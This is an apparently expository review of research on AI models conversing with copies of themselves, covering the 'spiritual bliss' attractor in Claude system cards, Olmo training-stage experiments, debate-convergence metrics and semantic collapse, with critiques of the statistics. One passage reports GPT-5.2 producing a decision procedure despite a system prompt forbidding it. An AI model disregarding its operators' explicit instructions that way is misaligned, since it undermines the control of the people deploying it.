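The theorem also suggests a test in which experimenters vary how informative the data are. This should change only the speed of convergence for learners who sample from their posterior, but the end state for the other learners in the table. The test would not detect a model that copies proportions, because more coin flips per step would only delay its arrival at the extremes, so experimenters would also need to vary the starting point. The lifespan result held across different starting points in six models, so it is the best candidate here for a real prior. It still lacks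 the check Zhu and Griffiths made in the causal task, where they used the elicited prior to predict the model's answers to new questions outside the chain.

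## Language models in conversation with each other

A retelling chain passes on only the latest text, but when two models talk, each reads the whole conversation so far, including its own messages. Each model receives its partner's messages as user messages, so both read the same text with the roles reversed. If the models have no task, they often drift to a theme typical of the model, and then their messages dwindle to farewells, emoji or repeated lines. Many models' conversations dwindle this way, but the theme changes with a model's training, so the loop alone is unlikely to produce the theme.

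### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the then-new model, describes conversations between two copies of the model that began with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of them, the copies soon discussed consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic messages. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

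Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared 95.7 times per conversation on average, or about three times per turn. "Dance" appeared 60.0 times, "eternal" 53.8 times and "love" 52.8 times, each in at least 95 per cent of conversations. There are no matching counts for conversations with people, so it is hard to say how unusual the counts are for more ordinary words on the list, such as "every" and "always". The averages can also be misleading. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but 2,725 of its 3,000 uses came from a single conversation.

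The 90 per cent figure refers to the early turn to consciousness, though it is often cited as the rate of spiritual bliss. Anthropic says only that "most" conversations reached the later spiritual phase.

Anthropic also let the copies end the conversation at any time. They did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually before any spiritual messages, emoji or silence. The final state therefore depends on a rule that keeps the conversation going past its natural ending. The models have probably seen little text that continues past that point, because ordinary conversations stop after the goodbyes.

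The same state appeared in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests within 50 turns, even when the model had a specific and sometimes harmful task. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports a follow-up with 1,160 simulated conversations per model. Spiritual declarations were rare, with no clear difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The follow-up used somewhat different tests and reported an average score instead of a count, so its result doesn't contradict the 13 per cent figure.

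### Later Claude models

Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview compares several Claude models, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The opening instructions were variants of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The most common topic was the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50 per cent), how far the exchange was a performance for Opus 4.6 (46 per cent), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50 per cent).

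Opus 4.1 ended 32 per cent of its conversations in spiritual bliss, but no model from the 4.5 generation onward did so. Conversations dwindled to exchanges of single emoji 66 per cent of the time with Sonnet 4.6 and 57 per cent with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, and 55 per cent of its conversations ended with the two copies repeatedly discussing their inability to stop. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

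The topic changed less than the labels suggest. Mythos Preview's uncertainty is about its own experience, and its most common opening is a question about the other copy's experience. Both would probably have counted in the 2025 card as discussion of the models' existence and experience. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the 2026 card, gives a further 30 per cent for "introspection", read from the card's chart, so about four fifths of Mythos Preview's conversations may have been mainly about the model's own mind. The summary also puts consciousness at about 35 per cent for Opus 4, compared with the earlier 90 to 100 per cent, probably because the newer count allows only one main topic per conversation.

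Relabelling is a less plausible explanation for the changed endings, because strings of celebratory emoji are easy to recognise and count. Anthropic has released newer models since this comparison, and they may also behave differently.

### Other models and Olmo's training stages

In experiments posted on a research forum in 2026, researchers had copies of other companies' models talk to each other for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. They judged the results by reading the transcripts and did not measure activations or embeddings. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures, then refine them through numbered versions. A conversation that began with climbing ended with both copies repeating a line about how gyms grade their routes.

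The researchers then wrote a system prompt that forbade GPT-5.2 from designing frameworks, numbering versions or building decision trees. By turn 22, it had produced a branching decision procedure anyway. When they also set climbing as the topic, three runs stayed on climbing, but the late messages diagnosed falls as chains of cause and effect, much as the model usually analyses a procedure.

The most useful experiment used Olmo, a family of open models with available checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. Olmo first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally receives rewards for its own answers (reinforcement learning). The table describes conversations at each stage.

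| Training stage | What happened in the conversations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Safety guidelines repeated with growing chains of postscripts |
| Fine-tuning, step 6,000 | Word-for-word repetition from all five prompts |
| Preference training | Varied content, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story that kept advancing |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Varied content, including physics and gene editing |
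| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Short meditative messages from four of the five prompts |
| Released model | Short meditative messages from two of the five prompts |

The architecture and the kind of loop stayed the same, so the differences must come from training or from chance. Each stage had only five conversations, so the drop from four meditative endings to two could easily be chance. The change from repetition in every conversation to varied content is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers found no single theme typical of Olmo, so some models may not have a distinctive end state.

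A single model can also have several end states. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, Bricknell (2026) found distinct clusters of end states in DeepSeek-V3, and the input conversation predicted which cluster a run would reach. We would expect this of a loop with several basins of attraction.

### Measuring how partners pull each other

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The abstract mentions seven models, but the methods section lists ten. Two copies of one model (self-play) or two different models (mixed play) took opposite sides. The researchers used SBERT, a separate sentence-embedding model, to convert each message into 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for the topic. Their "representation space" therefore describes the text of the debates and contains no activations from the models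 that wrote it.

When models debated copies of themselves, the messages of different models started close together and moved apart as the debate went on. The same pattern appeared when neither copy had a side to defend. Selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with other random seeds. Ko and Geiping call each model's region of final messages an "attractor-like basin".

They support this with a separation score, but identical models can also pass this test. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the average squared distance of one model's messages from their own centre. If two identical models each produce messages at −1 and 1, the squared distances between their messages are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, and the average squared distance from the centre is 1, so the score is 2. Any model scores above 1 if its nearest neighbour's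 messages vary at all, so the finding that every model did so adds no support. Four of the eight models in the comparison scored below 2. The plots of the debates moving apart are better evidence.

For mixed play, the researchers measured how far model A moved toward its partner B:

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

Here a and b are the final messages of A and B in self-play, and m is A's final message when it debates B. A value of 0 means A did not move toward B, and 1 means it moved the full distance. The off-axis drift is A's movement in all other directions, divided by the distance between a and b.

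| Model | Average pull toward partner (α) | Off-axis drift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Ko and Geiping conclude that Claude Haiku resists its partners and attracts them, while GPT-4.1 nano is highly malleable. But α can be positive even when B has no influence on A. Suppose A ends at (0, 1, 0, 0) in self-play and at (0, 0, 1, 0) in mixed play, and these differ only by chance. If B's self-play message is (1, 0, 0, 1), then α is 1/3 and the off-axis drift is 0.75. A's self-play message a contains a chance deviation that a new message from A is unlikely to repeat, and losing that deviation counts as movement toward B. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, averaging over topics doesn't remove this bias, which makes a more variable model look more malleable. Replacing m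 with A's final message from a new self-play debate would show how large the bias is.

The distance between the two partners' final messages doesn't have this problem. Averaged over 17 pairs, it was 23.6 per cent smaller when the two models debated each other than when each debated itself separately. The reduction reached 68.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended 1.3 per cent further apart. Part of the reduction may arise because two messages from the same conversation discuss the same details.

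The clearest sign that models influence each other is in specific habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. Another language model scored each message for this habit on a scale from 0 to 1. In self-play, Claude Haiku averaged 0.331, and the next highest, Qwen 3.5, averaged 0.116. Models that debated Claude Haiku also commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play. Opinions followed no such simple pattern, as some models moved toward neutral answers on a questionnaire whichever side they defended, while Grok kept a strongly supportive stance.

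### A thousand rounds without a topic

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic or goal. They ran the experiment three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Every ten rounds, they converted the text into a vector using a separate OpenAI embedding model, so their main measurements also describe the text, not the conversing models' activations.

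The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning changed little. The average cosine distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192. Separate runs of the same model also stayed fairly similar to each other. The researchers call this combination semantic collapse.

A small distance from the start can also mean that little happened. All runs of a model began under the same conditions, so their similarity doesn't show that runs with different starts would converge. The Opus 4 conversations would even score high on this measure, because they moved far from their opening greetings before gradually falling silent.

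A better measure of narrowing is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of texts contains, here divided by the number of texts. The score fell by 0.020 from the early to the late rounds, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.003 to 0.038. Discussions between people on Reddit scored 0.313 higher than model conversations on the same topics. The two calculations divide the text differently, so they are only roughly comparable, but most of the lack of variety seems to have been there from the start. People on Reddit also bring in news and experiences, while the models had only the conversation and their weights to draw on.

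Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including different prompts, mixed groups of models, more participants and random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiments could have missed modest gains.

Two results show that embedding distance can be a poor measure of the variety of ideas. Raising Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 2 increased its vocabulary about 36-fold, but the embedding distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Text at that temperature is often close to random words, and the embedding model may give different jumbles similar embeddings. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate runs more different only because each one repeated its own nonsense.

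The random disturbances made the measurements fluctuate but didn't move the conversations anywhere new for long. The researchers compare this to a spring that pulls harder the further it stretches. Showing that the pull on a conversation also grows with distance would require testing disturbances of different sizes.

### What the analysis of internals adds

Kong and colleagues replayed finished transcripts through Llama 3 8B and recorded its activations. Llama was reading the text and may not have written it. In 759 cases where an earlier sequence could continue, Llama ranked the sequence's previous continuation first 61.1 per cent of the time. Attention heads that copy earlier text contributed to this, and they retrieved that text slightly more strongly as the conversation went on.

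These heads respond this way to any text with repeated sequences, so the replay doesn't show that the conversation would have stayed varied without the heads.

The researchers also found that words common in the early rounds persisted while rare ones disappeared. Some of this would happen in any text, because a word that occurs once in ten intervals on average is missing from about 90 per cent of them even when nothing changes. Human conversations of the same length would be a useful baseline.

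The conversations still differed by model after 1,000 rounds. At that point, a classifier trained on shorter runs gave the correct model an average probability of 0.97 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Competing explanations

According to Ko and Geiping, Alexander (2025) attributes spiritual bliss to amplification. Each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone, so a small bias grows from turn to turn. If each reply were 10 per cent warmer than the last, the tone would be about 17 times as warm after 30 turns. This would explain why a tendency barely visible in one answer dominates a long conversation. An experimenter could test this by giving the model single messages of varying warmth and checking whether its replies are, on average, warmer than the messages.

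Models don't seem to always amplify each other's opinions. In Ko and Geiping's self-play discussions without assigned sides, opinions settled at a different level for each model and did not keep becoming more extreme. Escalation can also happen without a partner that amplifies anything. Anthropic found that when a simulated or real user sent Mythos Preview only "hi" over and over, the model spent about seven turns acknowledging the pattern, then told increasingly elaborate stories for 50 to 100 turns. Its replies finally shrank to one or two emoji or "hi"s. The model could still have amplified its own earlier messages, which remained in the conversation.

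Another possible explanation, which the forum researchers considered, is that the models drift away from the kind of text they were trained on and fall back on the repeated patterns and gibberish of their initial training. A conversation between two assistants is unusual, and the program's labels can make it more so. The LessWrong commenter wyatt walls notes that some Claude models struggle to accept that they are talking to another Claude unless the prompt explains it. In one apparent attractor, a reply from Opus 4.5 began with a label for the user's turn, so the model may have lost track of its role.

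Two results suggest that unfamiliar roles aren't the whole cause, though neither is decisive. The forum researchers had one copy of Grok play a human user, which should have restored ordinary conversation if roles were the only problem. The conversation began with a question about spreadsheets but later became a frantic mixture of fantasy football, video games and beer. Olmo's loops after fine-tuning consisted of polite assistant phrases, which are typical of that training stage and not of raw web text. However, a model playing a user doesn't write quite like a person, and there were no conversations with Olmo before fine-tuning to compare.

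A related account is that the end state is part of the character that training gives a model. As Ko and Geiping summarise it, Nostalgebraist (2025) argues that training defines the assistant's character only loosely, so patterns from the training text fill the gaps. Ko and Geiping also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in models' activations along which the assistant character drifts in long conversations. Position along this direction measures the speaking model's own state, unlike an embedding of the text. But drift along it doesn't establish an attractor, and the direction could reflect the conversation's topic.

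Kong and colleagues favour a more general cause, the feedback that arises whenever a model generates text from its own earlier output. They found the same early movement and later slowing when a single model talked to itself. The slowing persisted when they used steering to cut Llama 3 8B's tendency to comply with its partner by 58 per cent, and when they used models with weaker safety training. These results suggest that neither excessive agreement nor safety training is necessary for the slowing. Other parts of the models' training could still be a cause, and a conversation without new information might level off whoever the speakers are.

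The change between Claude generations is the best evidence for deciding among these accounts. Anthropic compared the models in the same set-up, and bliss endings fell from 32 per cent to zero. General feedback cannot explain the fall, because all the models generate text from their own earlier output. Amplification can explain it only if training changed which bias the models amplify or how strongly they amplify it. The Olmo checkpoints also suggest that training matters, though with far fewer conversations. The most plausible combination of these accounts is that a closed conversation tends to run out of new material, and training determines what remains. It is still unclear which part of training removed the old endings. Changes in the training text, changes in the reward or deliberate work on the model's character could all have done so.

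### Preference or style

Anthropic reported the Opus 4 conversations as part of a welfare assessment because they might reveal preferences that don't depend on a user's request. There is a reasonable case for this view. The theme recurred in nearly all the conversations and also appeared with real users. Among 250,000 conversations from early testing, Anthropic's screening tool flagged 1,787 for extreme happiness or joy, and 3.87 per cent of these (about 70) involved deep discussions of consciousness. In separate tests of task preferences, Opus 4 favoured free-choice tasks over prescribed ones. When shown the transcripts, it described the conversations as positive and worth continuing.

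The last point is weak evidence, since the training that produced the conversations also shaped the model's comments on them. Anthropic discusses style more in the Mythos Preview card. It finds distinct "personalities" in the models' topics and favourite emoji but says it is unclear whether these are more than trained stylistic tendencies. It also observes that the conversations lose direction without an outside goal. The Claude 4.1 card likewise takes no confident position on whether expressions of feeling reflect conscious states.

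The change between generations doesn't settle whether the models are showing a preference or only a style, because training could change either. A preference should affect what a model does when it has alternatives, and it should survive changes in wording. The option to leave is a partial test of this. Opus 4 stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase, so it didn't choose to continue to that state, but it may have had no way to anticipate it. Offering the choice again at turn 20, between continuing and starting an unrelated task, would better distinguish a lack of preference from a failure to anticipate the state, especially if continuing meant giving something up.
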